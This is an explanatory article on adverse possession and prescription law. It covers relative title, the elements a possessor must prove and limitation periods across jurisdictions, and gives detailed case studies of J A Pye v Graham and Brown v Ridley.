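# Adverse possession, prescription and how long possession becomes rightful title

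## What the law means by possession, title and the running of time

Adverse possession is a rule of property law under which someone who occupies another person's land for long enough, openly and without permission, becomes its owner. The paper owner, the person named on the deeds or the register, has a fixed period in which to sue, usually between five and thirty years. An owner who doesn't sue in that time loses the land. The occupier pays nothing for it and may have started as a trespasser. Defenders of the rule mostly argue that it keeps property stable and protects the plans people have based on existing arrangements. The same question of when long possession should become rightful title arises with looted paintings, land taken from Indigenous peoples, territory that a state has governed for generations, and digital assets that software can control.

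When a court rejects an owner's claim because it came too late, it settles who has legal title. It does not decide whether the possessor acquired the thing fairly or whether the owner still has a moral complaint. In some of the hardest disputes, the law is clear and the difficulty lies in these moral questions.

### Possession and relative title

Possession is physical control of a thing together with the intention to control it for oneself. A farmhand who ploughs a field for a farmer does not possess it, because the farmer possesses it through the farmhand. Title is a legally enforceable claim to a thing. In the common law (the English legal tradition and its descendants), several people can have title to the same field at once, and one person's title may be better than another's.

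The classic case is *Armory v Delamirie* (1722). A chimney sweeper's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to learn what it was. The apprentice pretended to weigh it, took out the stones and, when the boy refused three halfpence for the jewel, handed back the empty socket. The boy sued the goldsmith, and the court held that a finder could bring such a claim. Whoever had lost the jewel presumably had a better right to it than the boy, but that did not help the goldsmith, whose claim was worse than the boy's.

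Under *Asher v Whitlock* (1865), possession of land is by itself good title against anyone who cannot show an earlier and therefore better right. In *Jason Paul Costello v Chief Constable of Derbyshire Constabulary* (2001), the Court of Appeal gave possession obtained by theft the same protection as possession obtained lawfully, against everyone except a person with a better title. A squatter, someone who occupies land without right, can therefore sue a later intruder from the first day and loses only to someone with an older title.

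Lawyers disagree about what interest a squatter has. On one view, it is a bare right that lasts only as long as the possession does. Rostill (2016), in *Fundamentals of Property Law*, argues that a squatter acquires a fee simple at once, the same full and inheritable interest that the paper owner has, but ranked below the paper owner's. Rostill keeps the word "ownership" for whoever holds the highest-ranked title. If that is right, the passing of time removes the paper owner's higher-ranked title but gives the squatter no new one.

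Rostill cites the comparative lawyers W. W. Buckland and A. D. McNair, who held that Roman ownership was absolute, with a limited exception, so a person who owned a thing owned it against everyone. Such a system needs some event that makes the possessor the owner.

### Barring the old claim, or creating a new one

English law mostly uses limitation, a deadline on lawsuits. Under section 15 of the *Limitation Act 1980*, nobody may sue to recover land more than twelve years after the right to sue arose, and section 17 then extinguishes the title of an owner who missed the deadline. The squatter receives no conveyance but keeps a title that no longer has a better one above it.

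Acquisitive prescription gives the possessor ownership after a set period and is found mainly in civil-law systems, which descend from Roman law. The property journal Estates Gazette distinguishes title by prescription, which comes "as of right", from title by limitation, which comes "as of wrong". In practice, limitation also differs in that it works claimant by claimant, so a squatter who has outlasted one claimant may not have outlasted them all. For example, if trustees hold the land for beneficiaries, the trustees' title survives until time has also run out for every beneficiary.

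The two mechanisms overlap more than their definitions suggest. American adverse possession began as a deadline on lawsuits, yet American courts treat a successful possessor as having acquired title. Jewish law takes a third approach. *Chazakah* (Klarfeld, 2004) describes a doctrine under which long possession is only evidence that the possessor once acquired the land properly, and the original owner may rebut it. An admitted trespasser gains no title under chazakah, however many years pass.

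Adverse possession and prescription are both old. *Unifying Adverse Possession and Prescription* (Inaraja Vera, 2026) traces adverse possession to Roman *usucapio*, which let people become owners of things they had possessed continuously and in good faith (honestly believing the things were theirs). The Twelve Tables, the Roman code of about 450 BC, already recognised it. At one stage the required period was ten years for land and three for movable things.

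England approached the problem by restricting lawsuits, at first clumsily. Under the medieval Statute of Westminster, claimants had to show that they or their ancestors had owned the land on or after the day of Richard I's coronation in 1189. Because the date was fixed, this stopped being a test of recent ownership as time passed. In 1540, under Henry VIII, Parliament replaced the fixed date with a period of years. A statute of 1623 set the period at twenty years, and the *Real Property Limitation Act 1874* reduced it to twelve.

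### Rights of way, and a proposal to merge the doctrines

Common lawyers also use "prescription" in a narrower sense, for gaining a right to *use* land that someone else continues to own, usually an easement such as a right to cross a neighbour's field. From around the thirteenth century, English courts accepted easements based on use going back beyond human memory. That was nearly impossible to prove, so the courts fixed the beginning of human memory, again at 1189, and eventually accepted a minimum number of years of use instead. They presumed from such long use that a past owner had granted the right in a document since lost. American courts have mostly abandoned this fiction.

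A recent Colorado dispute shows how closely the two doctrines are related. Taralyn Romero bought a parcel beside a creek in 2021 and fenced part of an area that the public had used for decades. Jefferson County sued, claiming that it owned the area under its deed. If that claim failed, the county argued that it had acquired the area by adverse possession, having maintained and used it for more than thirty-five years. If that also failed, it claimed to have gained an easement for public recreation by prescription. The parties settled in 2023. The county paid $250,000, and Romero gave up any claim to part of the land.

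Inaraja Vera uses the case to introduce a proposal that American state legislatures abolish the distinction and enact a single doctrine called acquisitive prescription. The traditional scheme divides rights into possessory ones, like ownership, and non-possessory ones, like easements, and requires more proof for possessory rights. But rights differ by degree. An easement to use part of someone's land as a driveway and yard can leave the owner with very little to do there. Some courts have demanded the full proof of adverse possession for such broad easements, even though an easement is by definition non-possessory. Some states also require an adverse possessor to have paid the property taxes, which is hard to do for water rights because authorities do not usually tax them separately from land.

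The proposal would require claimants to prove a use that matches the right they want. Someone who wants an exclusive right would have to show exclusive use, and someone who wants full ownership would have to show the range of uses an owner makes. The old rules would still apply to people who had already begun their use or possession.

The matching seems to be the valuable part, and a legislature could adopt it while keeping both names. Inaraja Vera concedes that a merger would not by itself compel courts or legislatures to fix anything. Still, the labels can matter a lot. In Georgia the period is seven years for prescription and twenty for adverse possession, so how a judge classifies a very broad easement may change the required period by thirteen years.

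### What the possessor must prove

American courts usually list five elements for adverse possession. English courts reach much the same result by asking whether the squatter had possession, whether the owner consented, and whether the possession lasted the full period.

The possession must be *actual*. Someone who merely pays attention to a vacant lot, or tells people it is theirs, has no case. Under the English test, which Slade J set out in *Powell v McFarlane* (1977) and the House of Lords later approved, the squatter must have dealt with the land as an occupying owner might have, and nobody else must have done so. The acts required depend on the land. HM Land Registry's *Practice guide 5*, written for solicitors in England and Wales, treats fencing on previously open ground as strong evidence of possession, but not as essential or conclusive.

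Possession must also be *open* enough that the owner knows or ought to know about it. Never visiting the land does not give the owner extra time.

*Exclusive* possession means that the possessor shuts out the owner and the public to the extent an owner would. The possessor need not be the only person who ever uses the land. In *Some Issues in the Law of Adverse Possession*, the barristers Radley-Gardner and Briggs collect cases in which owners lost even though they had made some use of the land. One owner had wooden props standing on it to support the building next door, and another turned heifers onto it in winter. Squatters can possess land jointly, but only if they have some shared understanding that they are doing so. Squatters in separate flats around the Oval in London failed to claim whole blocks because each had occupied a flat on their own account.

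*Continuous* possession does not require constant presence, but a squatter who abandons the land before the period ends loses all the time already accumulated. When someone next takes possession, the count starts again from zero.

Finally, the possession must be without permission. American courts call this element hostility, a misleading term because it has nothing to do with ill feeling. Tenants and invited users cannot be in adverse possession while their lease or licence (a permission to use the land) lasts. Under Schedule 1 to the *Limitation Act 1980*, however, a court needs some real basis for finding permission and may not presume it merely because the occupation does not interfere with the owner's plans.

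English law also requires an intention to possess, meaning an intention to exclude everyone, including the paper owner, as far as is practicable and the law allows. The squatter need not intend to become the owner. Most difficulties arise when conduct is ambiguous. Walking across a field for years may create a right of way, but does not by itself show an intention to possess the field.

Some jurisdictions also require good faith, though judges and legislatures have long disagreed about this requirement. Some American states require payment of property taxes, or "colour of title", a document that appears to transfer the land but is legally defective. According to Klarfeld, most states also require clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the "more likely than not" test used in ordinary civil cases.

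### Stopping the clock, and passing it on

An owner can end adverse possession by suing in time and recovering the land. A lawsuit that the court later dismisses is not enough. A letter demanding the land back is not enough either, as the Court of Appeal held in *Mount Carmel Investments v Peter Thurlow* (1988). The English rule is therefore harsher than it looks, since most owners would try a letter first.

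If the owner permits the possession by granting the squatter a lease or a licence, it stops being adverse and no time runs while the arrangement lasts.

The squatter can also restart the limitation period, often by accident. Under section 29 of the *Limitation Act 1980*, if a squatter acknowledges the owner's title in writing and signs it, the owner's twelve years start again from that date. A signed offer to buy the land counts, so a squatter who tries to settle the matter may lose a decade of accrued time. A spoken admission does not restart the period, though it may be evidence that the squatter never intended to possess the land. Once the full period has run, no acknowledgment revives the owner's claim.

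Successive squatters can often add their years together. For unregistered land, where title rests on old deeds rather than an entry in the public register, one squatter may sell, bequeath or hand over the land to the next, provided there is no gap in possession. Even a squatter who throws out another gets the benefit of the earlier years against the owner. In HM Land Registry's example, B dispossesses A, the owner, in 1986, and C dispossesses B in 1994. A's claim expires in 1998, twelve years after A lost the land, but B can still sue C until 2006. Radley-Gardner and Briggs think this is probably the law. For registered land, the rules on adding years together are now much narrower.

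### A fence, a sale and a letter

Suppose Amy holds the deeds to an unregistered farm in England. In June 1981 her neighbour Ben fences a strip of it into his own field and grazes sheep there without asking. In June 1985 Amy sells the farm, including the strip, to Carol. In June 1990 Carol notices that the fence is in the wrong place and writes to Ben demanding the strip back. Ben ignores her, and she sues in 1994.

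| Period | Best title to the strip | Ben's position |
|---|---|---|
| Before June 1981 | Amy | None |
| June 1981 to June 1985 | Amy | A title good against everyone except Amy |
| June 1985 to June 1990 | Carol | A title good against everyone except Carol; Amy's four years still count |
| June 1990 to June 1993 | Carol | The same; the letter has changed nothing |
| From June 1993 | Ben | Owner; Carol's title is extinct |

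The sale gave Carol no extra time, because a buyer claims through the seller and gets only what is left of the seller's time. She had eight years left when she bought and three left when she wrote. If she had sued in 1992 and won, she would have kept the strip. If Ben had answered her letter in June 1990 with a signed offer to buy, a new twelve-year period would have run until June 2002. By 1994 she was a year too late, and even a signed admission from Ben that the strip had been hers could not have revived her claim.

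The example has to be set in the 1980s, in a district where a sale did not yet trigger registration, because a sale today would put Carol's title on the register. As HM Land Registry's *Practice guide 4* explains, registered land has had a separate regime since the Land Registration Act 2002 came into force.

### How long it takes, and what is exempt

The required period of possession varies widely, even within one country. In England and Wales, a possessor of registered land can apply for title after ten years but must meet further conditions, according to the law firm Devonshires in *Adverse possession 10 years immediately preceding or any 10 years*. Brazil has one of the shortest periods. Under Article 183 of its 1988 constitution, a person can become the owner of an urban plot of up to 250 square metres after living on it for five years without opposition, if they own no other property.

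| Jurisdiction | Years | Conditions worth noting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, unregistered land | 12 | No good faith needed | *Limitation Act 1980* |
| England and Wales, registered land | 10 | Application to the registry, with further conditions | Devonshires |
| California | 5 | Payment of property taxes | Klarfeld |
| Missouri | 10 | The five usual elements | Inaraja Vera |
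| Georgia | 20 | Good faith | Inaraja Vera; Klarfeld |
| Louisiana | 30 | No good faith or title document needed | Klarfeld |
| Brazil, small urban plots | 5 | Use as a home; no other property | Constitution, Article 183 |

Klarfeld found outliers in Arizona, where three years could be enough in some circumstances, and in New Jersey, which required sixty years for woodland.

Public land often gets special protection. Brazil's urban rule does not apply to it. In England and Wales the Crown, here including government departments, has thirty years to sue instead of twelve, and sixty for foreshore. Bishops and vicars of the Church of England also get thirty years, but Oxford and Cambridge colleges get only the ordinary twelve. When a company dissolves, its land normally passes to the Crown, so a squatter who has occupied it for eleven years may have nineteen more to wait. Squatters can never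 acquire the surface of a highway that the public pays to maintain.

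## The Berkshire farmland that a registered owner lost

In 2002 the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, held that a property company had lost 57 acres (23 hectares) of Berkshire farmland to the family next door. The land was registered, and the family had known that it belonged to the company. The case, *J A Pye (Oxford) Ltd v Graham*, is the leading English authority on what a squatter must intend. The company then complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which had to decide whether a state may let an owner lose land this way without compensation.

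### Four fields kept for building

Neuberger J's trial judgment, in Estates Gazette's *JA Pye (Oxford) Ltd and another v Graham and another*, has the fullest account of the facts. Pye, a developer, bought Henwick Manor, near Thatcham, between 1975 and 1977. It sold the farmhouse and about 165 acres in 1977 but kept four fields, hoping to get planning permission. Until it did, it was willing to let whoever owned the farm graze the fields under yearly licences. John Graham and his wife bought the farm in 1982 for their son Michael, who ran it.

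On 1 February 1983 Pye sold John Graham the right to graze or mow the fields until 31 December for £2,000. The agreement stated that it was not a tenancy. When one field needed reseeding, Pye paid Graham £650 to do the work as its contractor, because its agent worried that Graham might become a tenant if he ploughed the field on his own account.

In January 1984 Pye refused to renew the licence because it expected to apply for planning permission and wanted possession of the land when it did. The Grahams should have left, but nobody made them, and in March Michael turned his cattle out onto the fields. In June Pye sold the family a single cut of hay for £1,100, which they finished by 31 August. A surveyor acting for the Grahams wrote to Pye in December 1984, asking for another cut or a new grazing licence, and again in May 1985. Pye answered neither letter. There is no direct evidence of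 any further contact until 1997.

The Grahams went on farming. They kept between 80 and 140 cattle on the land for most of each year, spread dung and fertiliser, and maintained the hedges, fences and ditches. The gate to the public road was padlocked, and the Grahams kept the key in their kitchen. In about 1994 they planted crops in the largest field.

Meanwhile, Pye dealt with the land on paper, but nothing it did interrupted the Grahams' possession. It hired planning consultants, transferred the fields to a subsidiary in 1986, granted a housebuilder an option over a strip for a relief road in 1989, and transferred that strip in 1994. Its managing director inspected the fields in 1993, but apparently only from the road and the drive.

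In 1997 Michael Graham registered cautions, which are warnings on the land register, claiming that the fields were now his. He died in a shooting accident in February 1998. Pye went to court on 30 April 1998 to have the cautions removed, and on 20 January 1999 it sued Graham's estate for possession.

The parties never agreed on what the land was worth. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Pye v United Kingdom* (2007), Pye put its loss at more than £10 million. The British government valued the land at £785,000 in 1996, when the twelve years ran out, and at £2.5 million in July 2002. A press report, Estates Gazette's *Law of adverse possession "now much simplified"* (2007), gave £21 million. Presumably much of the difference comes from valuing the land as fields or as building plots.

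Five courts ruled on the merits, and each one reversed the outcome of the last.

| Date | Court | Who won | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 February 2000 | High Court | The Grahams | Single judge |
| 6 February 2001 | Court of Appeal | Pye | Unanimous |
| 4 July 2002 | House of Lords | The Grahams | Unanimous |
| 15 November 2005 | European Court of Human Rights, Chamber | Pye, against the United Kingdom | 4–3 |
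| 30 August 2007 | European Court of Human Rights, Grand Chamber | The United Kingdom | 10–7 |

### Could someone willing to pay be in possession?

The hay licence ended on 31 August 1984, so if the Grahams were in adverse possession from the next day, Pye's twelve years ran out in 1996. The unanswered letters would not have helped Pye even if they had counted as written acknowledgments of its title and restarted the period in May 1985, because the twelve years would still have ended in May 1997, eleven months before Pye first went to court. The outcome therefore depended on whether the Grahams had taken possession at all. According to the practitioners' newsletter Litigation Letter, they had to have dispossessed Pye by 30 April 1986, twelve years before that first claim.

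Factual possession was the easier half. Neuberger J found it hard to see what more an occupying owner could have done with grazing land.

The intention to possess was a harder question because of a witness statement that Michael Graham prepared before he died but never signed. In it he said that he meant to carry on grazing until someone asked him to stop, and that he would happily have paid if Pye had asked for money. He "took advantage of the ability to use the land" because nobody challenged him. He knew that long occupation could make a person the owner, though he thought it took seven years. But he expected Pye or its agent to get in touch at some point.

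The Court of Appeal thought this defeated the Grahams' claim. In Estates Gazette's report of the appeal, Mummery LJ reasoned that the Grahams had begun as licensees with no intention of possessing the land, and that nothing had changed afterwards except that Pye's permission had lapsed. They used the fields only in ways the old agreement would have allowed. By Michael's own account, which went against his family's interests and which nobody contradicted, he was using someone else's land in the hope of a new licence. The court therefore held that the limitation period had never started to run.

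This has some merit. In 1983 Pye had possession of the fields while the Grahams' cattle grazed there, and it is odd that grazing the same cattle in the same fields should put the Grahams in possession a year later. When the family's counsel asked for permission to appeal, he pointed out that no earlier case had involved so large an area. In *J A Pye (Oxford) Ltd & Anor v Graham & Anor* (2001), the Court of Appeal replied that it had only applied settled law to special facts, and left the Lords to decide whether to hear the case.

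The Lords heard the case, and all five sided with the Grahams. According to Estates Gazette's summary of the ruling, a squatter dispossesses an owner simply by taking possession without the owner's consent, and the word "adverse" adds no other requirement. The squatter need only intend to possess the land, not to own it, and a court will normally infer that intention when someone occupies land and makes full use of it as an owner would.

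Lord Browne-Wilkinson, who gave the main speech, also disagreed with the Court of Appeal about the facts. In his view, a grazing licence would have covered some of what the Grahams did, but the rest made sense only if they meant to use the land as they thought best. They farmed it all year and did fertilising and maintenance work that would not have paid if Pye had taken the fields back. They also stayed after Pye had told them to leave and refused them a new licence.

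The willingness to pay did not matter because a squatter need only intend to exclude the owner as far as the law allows. The law allows the owner to come back until the twelve years are up, so a squatter who recognises this concedes nothing about who has possession in the meantime. Neuberger J contrasted a squatter who asks the owner to keep trespassers out, and so treats the owner as the one in possession, with a squatter who offers rent and is only proposing a different basis for staying. In the earlier case of *Ocean Estates v Pinder* (1969), a squatter admitted that he would have taken a lease if the owner had offered one, and Lord Diplock remarked that any candid squatter would be almost bound to say so. Treating such an admission as fatal would favour squatters who lied about it.

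Pye also argued that the grazing did not conflict with its plans, because it had no use for the fields until it got planning permission. This would once have been a good defence. In *Leigh v Jack* (1879) Bramwell LJ held that a squatter had to do something inconsistent with the owner's purpose in keeping the land. Later judges reached a similar result by presuming that an owner with future plans had given the squatter permission in the meantime, until Parliament abolished the presumption. The Court of Appeal still required very clear evidence that a squatter who knew of such plans intended to possess the land. The Lords held that it was quite wrong to consider the paper owner's intentions.

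*Squatter's intentions need not be hostile*, a comment for practitioners in Estates Gazette, called the decision a victory for people seeking title by possession. Under the decision, the mental element rarely affects the outcome of ordinary cases, because anyone who farms and fences a field like an owner will almost always satisfy it. This makes cases easier to predict, but it also puts an honest neighbour who would have paid in the same legal position as one who planned from the start to take the land.

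### Why the judges regretted the result

Neuberger J had decided for the Grahams but had called the outcome "draconian to the owner and a windfall for the squatter". The European Court of Human Rights quoted those words in *Case of J.A. Pye (Oxford) Ltd v. the United Kingdom* (2005). Adverse possession is supposed to remove uncertainty about who owns land, but here anyone could have identified the owner from the register.

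Lord Bingham agreed, but "with no enthusiasm", a phrase he borrowed from Neuberger J. He thought the Grahams had acted honourably and done what any other farmer would have done. But they had already used the land for free for twelve years, and he could not see why they should also get the title, or at least why they should not pay something for it. Lord Hope thought the lack of compensation mattered, but that the unfairness lay mainly in the lack of protection for a registered owner against losing land by oversight.

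The Lords had little room to act on any of this. The Limitation Act 1980 was unambiguous, and the Land Registration Act 1925 gave it effect for registered land. Because owners could not lose their title while their names were still on the register, section 75 of the 1925 Act treated them as holding the land in trust for the squatter once the limitation period had run. Pye therefore remained the registered owner but lost the land's entire value. The Human Rights Act 1998, which lets people rely on the European Convention on Human Rights in British courts, came fully into force only in October 2000, and Pye conceded that it was not retrospective.

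So the Grahams had the better legal title, but the judges who ruled for them thought that the family, though honest, had no moral claim to keep the land without paying for it.

### Pye against the United Kingdom

In Strasbourg, Pye brought its case against the state, which it accused of maintaining an unjust law. Article 1 of Protocol No. 1 to the Convention protects the peaceful enjoyment of possessions. A state may *deprive* people of possessions only in the public interest and under conditions set by law, and must normally pay an amount reasonably related to their value. It has more freedom to *control the use* of property. Either way, it must strike a fair balance between the general interest and the individual's rights.

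The government argued that none of this applied, because Pye had bought land that was always subject to the rules on adverse possession and had lost it to private individuals through its own inaction. The Strasbourg judges rejected this argument at both stages. They reasoned that Pye had owned the land until legislation ended its ownership, and that the state is responsible for its legislation.

In 2005 a Chamber of seven judges found a violation by four votes to three. The majority classed the loss as a deprivation. They accepted that twelve years was a fairly long time and that Pye could easily have protected itself. But Pye had lost its land without compensation, and the law had not required anyone to warn it. The majority considered this combination exceptionally severe.

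The government had the case referred to the Grand Chamber of seventeen judges, which found no violation by ten votes to seven. The majority reclassified the loss as a control of use, a strange description of losing 57 acres outright. It reasoned that the statutes were general rules for settling questions of title and were not designed to take land from anyone. The court had previously put even the forfeiture of an aircraft used to smuggle drugs in the same category. Five of the seven dissenters accepted the new classification but disagreed with the majority about whether the law struck a fair balance between the owner's rights and the public interest.

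### Compensation

The Grand Chamber majority said that a duty to compensate "would sit uneasily alongside the very concept of limitation periods". This seems right, because if late claimants could still collect the value of what they had lost, missing the deadline would only mean that the defendant owed them money instead of land. The majority gave no weight to the size of Pye's loss, since a limitation period has to apply to large and small claims alike. It added that many European states transfer title to long possessors without payment, and that Parliament had not introduced compensation when it reformed the English rules in 2002.

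The majority also did not object to the Grahams' windfall. In *James v United Kingdom* (1986) the court had upheld a law that let long-leasehold tenants buy their houses at below market value, even though some tenants made undeserved profits. On this point the five dissenters, Judges Rozakis, Bratza, Tsatsa-Nikolovska, Gyulumyan and Šikuta, had the stronger argument. The tenants in *James*, or their predecessors, had paid a capital sum for their leases and spent money for years on houses that were their homes. The Grahams had paid nothing for the land after 1984 and knew it was not theirs.

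On the main point, though, these dissenters conceded that compensation fits badly with limitation and that no system of adverse possession before the court seemed to provide it. They argued only that an owner who will get no compensation needs especially strong protection against losing the land.

Judge Loucaides, joined by Judge Kovler, accepted none of this. He called the loss a deprivation and thought it served no general interest. In his view, the system punished a lawful owner for taking too little interest in the property and rewarded the squatter.

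### Notice

The majority replied that Pye had enough protection. The twelve-year rule was more than a century old and could not have surprised a property company. Pye could have stopped the period from running by asking for rent, which the Grahams would have paid, or by suing. The new statute gave owners a warning, but it did not cover Pye's case, and Parliament's decision to improve the law did not show that the old version had violated the Convention.

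The joint dissenters answered that a right to sue is of little use to someone who does not know there is a reason to sue. The old law did not require a squatter to tell the owner anything during the twelve years. Parliament had since moved the burden to the person trying to displace the registered owner, and the dissenters thought it belonged there. They also found it significant that the English judges who had applied the old rules had called them unjust and disproportionate.

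The dissenters' argument is a persuasive criticism of the statute, because a letter to the address on the register costs almost nothing. But it is strongest for an owner who had never heard of the squatter, and Pye had told the Grahams to leave and then received two letters asking whether they could use the land. A formal notice in 1995 might well have prompted Pye to act, but it had reason to check long before then.

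The European Court of Human Rights followed the decision in 2008, when another company complained of losing land to a farmer. The decision also undercut a 2005 High Court ruling, *Beaulane Properties v Palmer*, in which the judge had used the Human Rights Act to interpret the old rules in favour of a registered owner. Those rules still govern some claims. Estates Gazette's *PP 2007/57* (2007) notes that squatters can rely on them if they had completed their twelve years of possession by 12 October 2003.

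### What did the rule achieve when the register named the owner?

The Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, had examined the case for adverse possession in 1998, and both Strasbourg judgments set out its analysis. It found four main arguments. The rule protects people from stale claims. It keeps land marketable when the owner has vanished, or when neighbours have swapped plots without registering the change. It spares hardship to people who spend money on land they wrongly believe is theirs. It also makes title cheaper to investigate, because a buyer need not trace the deeds back indefinitely. The Commission thought this last argument very strong for unregistered land but inapplicable to registered land, where a buyer consults the register instead.

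Hardly any of this applies to the Berkshire fields. Pye had not vanished, and the Grahams knew that Pye owned the land. The land could also still change hands. Pye granted an option over part of it and transferred that part to a housebuilder while the Grahams were in occupation.

The stale evidence in this case does little to justify adverse possession, because the court needed it only to decide the adverse possession claim. By the time of the trial a key witness was dead, his statement was an unsigned draft, and nobody could produce records of who had cut the hedges between 1985 and 1989. If registration had been conclusive, the court could have settled who owned the land without knowing anything about the hedges.

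The government also argued that land is scarce and that a deadline encourages owners to use it. Judge Loucaides replied that taxes or incentives could do this with less harm to owners, and that an owner may have good reasons to wait before building.

The best argument for the rule is that it prevents a deadlock after a claim is barred. Even the joint dissenters accepted that Parliament may reasonably set a deadline for recovering land. If the title stayed with the owner after that deadline, the owner could not get the land back, and the possessor could not show a buyer good title to it. The joint dissenters suggested that a law might protect a long occupier from summary eviction, or from a bill for past rent, without transferring the land. If that protection were permanent, it would produce the same deadlock. Extinguishing the old title avoids this, which is what the majority meant when they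 described the transfer as doing little more than regularising the parties' positions. They also held that a legislature may give more weight to long, unchallenged possession than to an entry in a register.

The best reply is that registered land does not need a deadline that runs without notice to the owner. The register shows who the owner is, so the owner can be asked before the title moves. If the owner has disappeared or does not care, the possessor can have the land and the deadlock never arises. If the owner objects, there is no uncertainty about ownership to resolve. The Land Registration Act 2002 is built largely on this idea, and it seems to secure nearly everything the old rule did for registered land with much less harm to owners. The Grand Chamber asked whether Parliament's choice was "manifestly without reasonable foundation" and whether the balance was fair. A law can pass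 that test while being worse than an obvious alternative, so the court did not have to decide whether the old rule was the better one.

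## The garden strip in Consett and whether a possessor must believe the land is theirs

The Land Registration Act 2002 abolished the rule under which Pye lost its fields. On registered land in England and Wales, possession no longer extinguishes the owner's title, however long it lasts. After ten years a squatter can apply to HM Land Registry to become the owner, but an owner who objects will usually keep the land. The main exception covers neighbours who have made a reasonable mistake about a boundary. In 2025 a couple in County Durham used it to gain a strip of their neighbour's land, even though their belief that they owned it had stopped being reasonable almost two years before they applied.

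In *Pye* it did not matter that the Grahams knew whose fields they were farming, but under the boundary exception the possessor's belief about who owned the land can decide the case.

### How a squatter applies for registered land

Under the *Land Registration Act 2002, Schedule 6* (2002), the applicant must have been in adverse possession for the ten years ending on the day of the application. A possessor whom the owner evicts without a court order can still apply within six months of the eviction, but no one can apply while the owner is suing them for possession.

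The registrar then notifies the owner, any mortgage lender and, if the land is leasehold, the landlord. They have 65 business days, about three months, to object, according to Pawlowski (2017). If nobody does, the law assumes that the owner has abandoned the land. The applicant becomes the owner and takes the land free of any mortgage, since the lender also had a chance to object. The Act bars applications while a mental disability prevents the owner from deciding how to respond.

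If the owner objects, the application fails unless it meets one of three conditions. The official explanatory notes to *Schedule 6* give examples of each.

The estoppel condition applies when it would be unconscionable for the owner to take the land back. For example, a squatter may have built on the land by mistake while the owner, who knew of the mistake, let the work continue. Another condition covers applicants who have some separate right to the land, such as buyers who paid the full price but never received a formal transfer.

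The boundary condition applies when the disputed land adjoins the applicant's own and the exact boundary has not been officially determined. The applicant, or a previous owner of the applicant's land, must have reasonably believed for at least ten years that the disputed land was theirs. A typical case is a housing estate whose builder put the fences in the wrong place. In the County Durham case, *Brown (Respondent) v Ridley and another (Appellants)*, Lord Briggs (2025) observed that the boundary condition seems to be the only one under which long possession is the real basis of the claim.

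A squatter whose application is rejected can apply again after two more years in possession, provided the owner has not sued or agreed to a lease or licence. The registrar must then register the squatter as owner even if the existing owner objects. The explanatory notes say that the two years give the owner time to evict the squatter or negotiate. An owner can therefore still lose land through inaction, but only after a warning. Pye would have received one, and could have kept its fields by objecting and then suing in time.

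Parliament brought the boundary condition into force in October 2004, a year after the rest of the schedule. Without that delay, some owners would have lost their right to sue overnight, because a neighbour with ten years' possession would have become entitled to the land.

### The Ridleys and their neighbour

Alistdair Brown owned rough, undeveloped land beside The Promenade in Consett. Richard and Sarah Ridley bought the house next door, Valley View. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, *Brown (Respondent) v Ridley and another (Appellants)* (2025), an earlier owner of Valley View had mistaken the line of the boundary and enclosed a strip of Brown's registered land with the garden fence and hedge. The Ridleys used the strip as garden and later as part of the site for a new house called Moonrakers.

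| Date | Event | Years of possession | Years of reasonable belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 September 2002 | Brown becomes the registered owner of his land | – | – |
| 8 July 2004 | The Ridleys become the registered owners of Valley View | 0 | 0 |
| July 2014 | Ten years pass | 10 | 10 |
| About February 2018 | The planning process for Moonrakers turns up evidence that the strip is not theirs | 13½ | 13½ |
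| October 2019 | Brown gives notice that the building work breaches the law on party walls | 15 | 13½ |
| 20 December 2019 | The Ridleys apply for the strip | 15½ | 13½ |

Brown objected, so the Ridleys had to rely on the boundary condition. Both sides eventually agreed that the strip fell within Brown's registered land, and the First-tier Tribunal, which hears disputed applications, found that the Ridleys had possessed it throughout. The remaining dispute was over what "ending" refers to in the rule that the belief must have lasted for at least ten years of the "period of adverse possession ending on the ...". If it refers to the ten years of belief, they must be the last ten, from December 2009 to December 2019, and the Ridleys had a reasonable belief for only about eight of those. If it refers to the period of possession, any ten years within that period will do, and the Ridleys had qualified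 by July 2014.

The First-tier Tribunal chose the lenient reading and found for the Ridleys. The Upper Tribunal also preferred that reading, but thought it was bound by *Zarb v Parry* (2011), in which the Court of Appeal had assumed the strict reading without hearing argument on the point. The case then went straight to the Supreme Court, where all five justices ruled for the Ridleys.

### Why any ten years will do

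Lord Briggs gave mainly practical reasons. On the strict reading, hardly anyone could use the right. Neighbours usually apply for a strip only after learning that it is not theirs, and they would have to apply on the very day they found out. But an application probably needs a surveyor, a plan and evidence of at least ten years of possession, sometimes by people who have since moved away. Sensible neighbours will also want legal advice and a chance to settle.

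Brown's counsel replied that courts could overlook a gap of a month or two under the *de minimis* principle, by which the law ignores trifles. Briggs answered that the time someone needs to make an application is not trifling. Parliament expressly gave squatters extra time where it wanted them to have it, as it did after an eviction.

Brown also argued that a squatter who learns the truth and stays deserves less than one who never learns it. Briggs thought the belief requirement was meant to exclude people who set out to take land they know belongs to someone else, and that either reading would exclude them. He did not accept that the Act is meant to make squatters apply promptly, since it lets them wait to be evicted or sued. The wording also slightly favoured the Ridleys, because the same schedule uses nearly the same phrase elsewhere to describe the period of possession.

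Most registered plans mark only the general position of a boundary, so the register can show that Brown owned the field without settling exactly where it ended. Briggs thought that long possession was most useful in filling this gap. The American property scholar Shoked similarly argues that imperfections in the American boundary system help make adverse possession necessary there. He is less content with the arrangement than Briggs, and thinks that keeping such a system is probably inefficient.

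The practical argument rules out a same-day deadline, but it doesn't justify giving squatters unlimited time. 39 Essex Chambers' *Adverse possession and the period of reasonable belief* (2025), a barristers' commentary, notes that the Law Commission recommended in 2018 a limit of twelve months after the squatter's belief ends. Only Parliament could have added such a limit, and it had not. The Ridleys took about twenty-one months and would have missed it. During that time they removed the old fence and hedge and began building.

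Their legal title is now secure. The moral case for it is strong for the years when they looked after what they took to be their own garden, but much weaker for what they did after February 2018, when they could have dealt with Brown before building.

### Do knowing trespassers win in America?

The leading American textbooks long taught that a possessor's honesty was irrelevant and that a court need only ask whether the owner could have sued to remove the possessor throughout the limitation period. Helmholz (1983), in *Adverse Possession and Subjective Intent*, tested this against what judges did in about 850 appellate opinions, most of those published since 1966. The opinions came from every part of the country except Louisiana, which has a civil-law system. He had hoped to produce statistics but found the cases too varied, so he looked for patterns instead.

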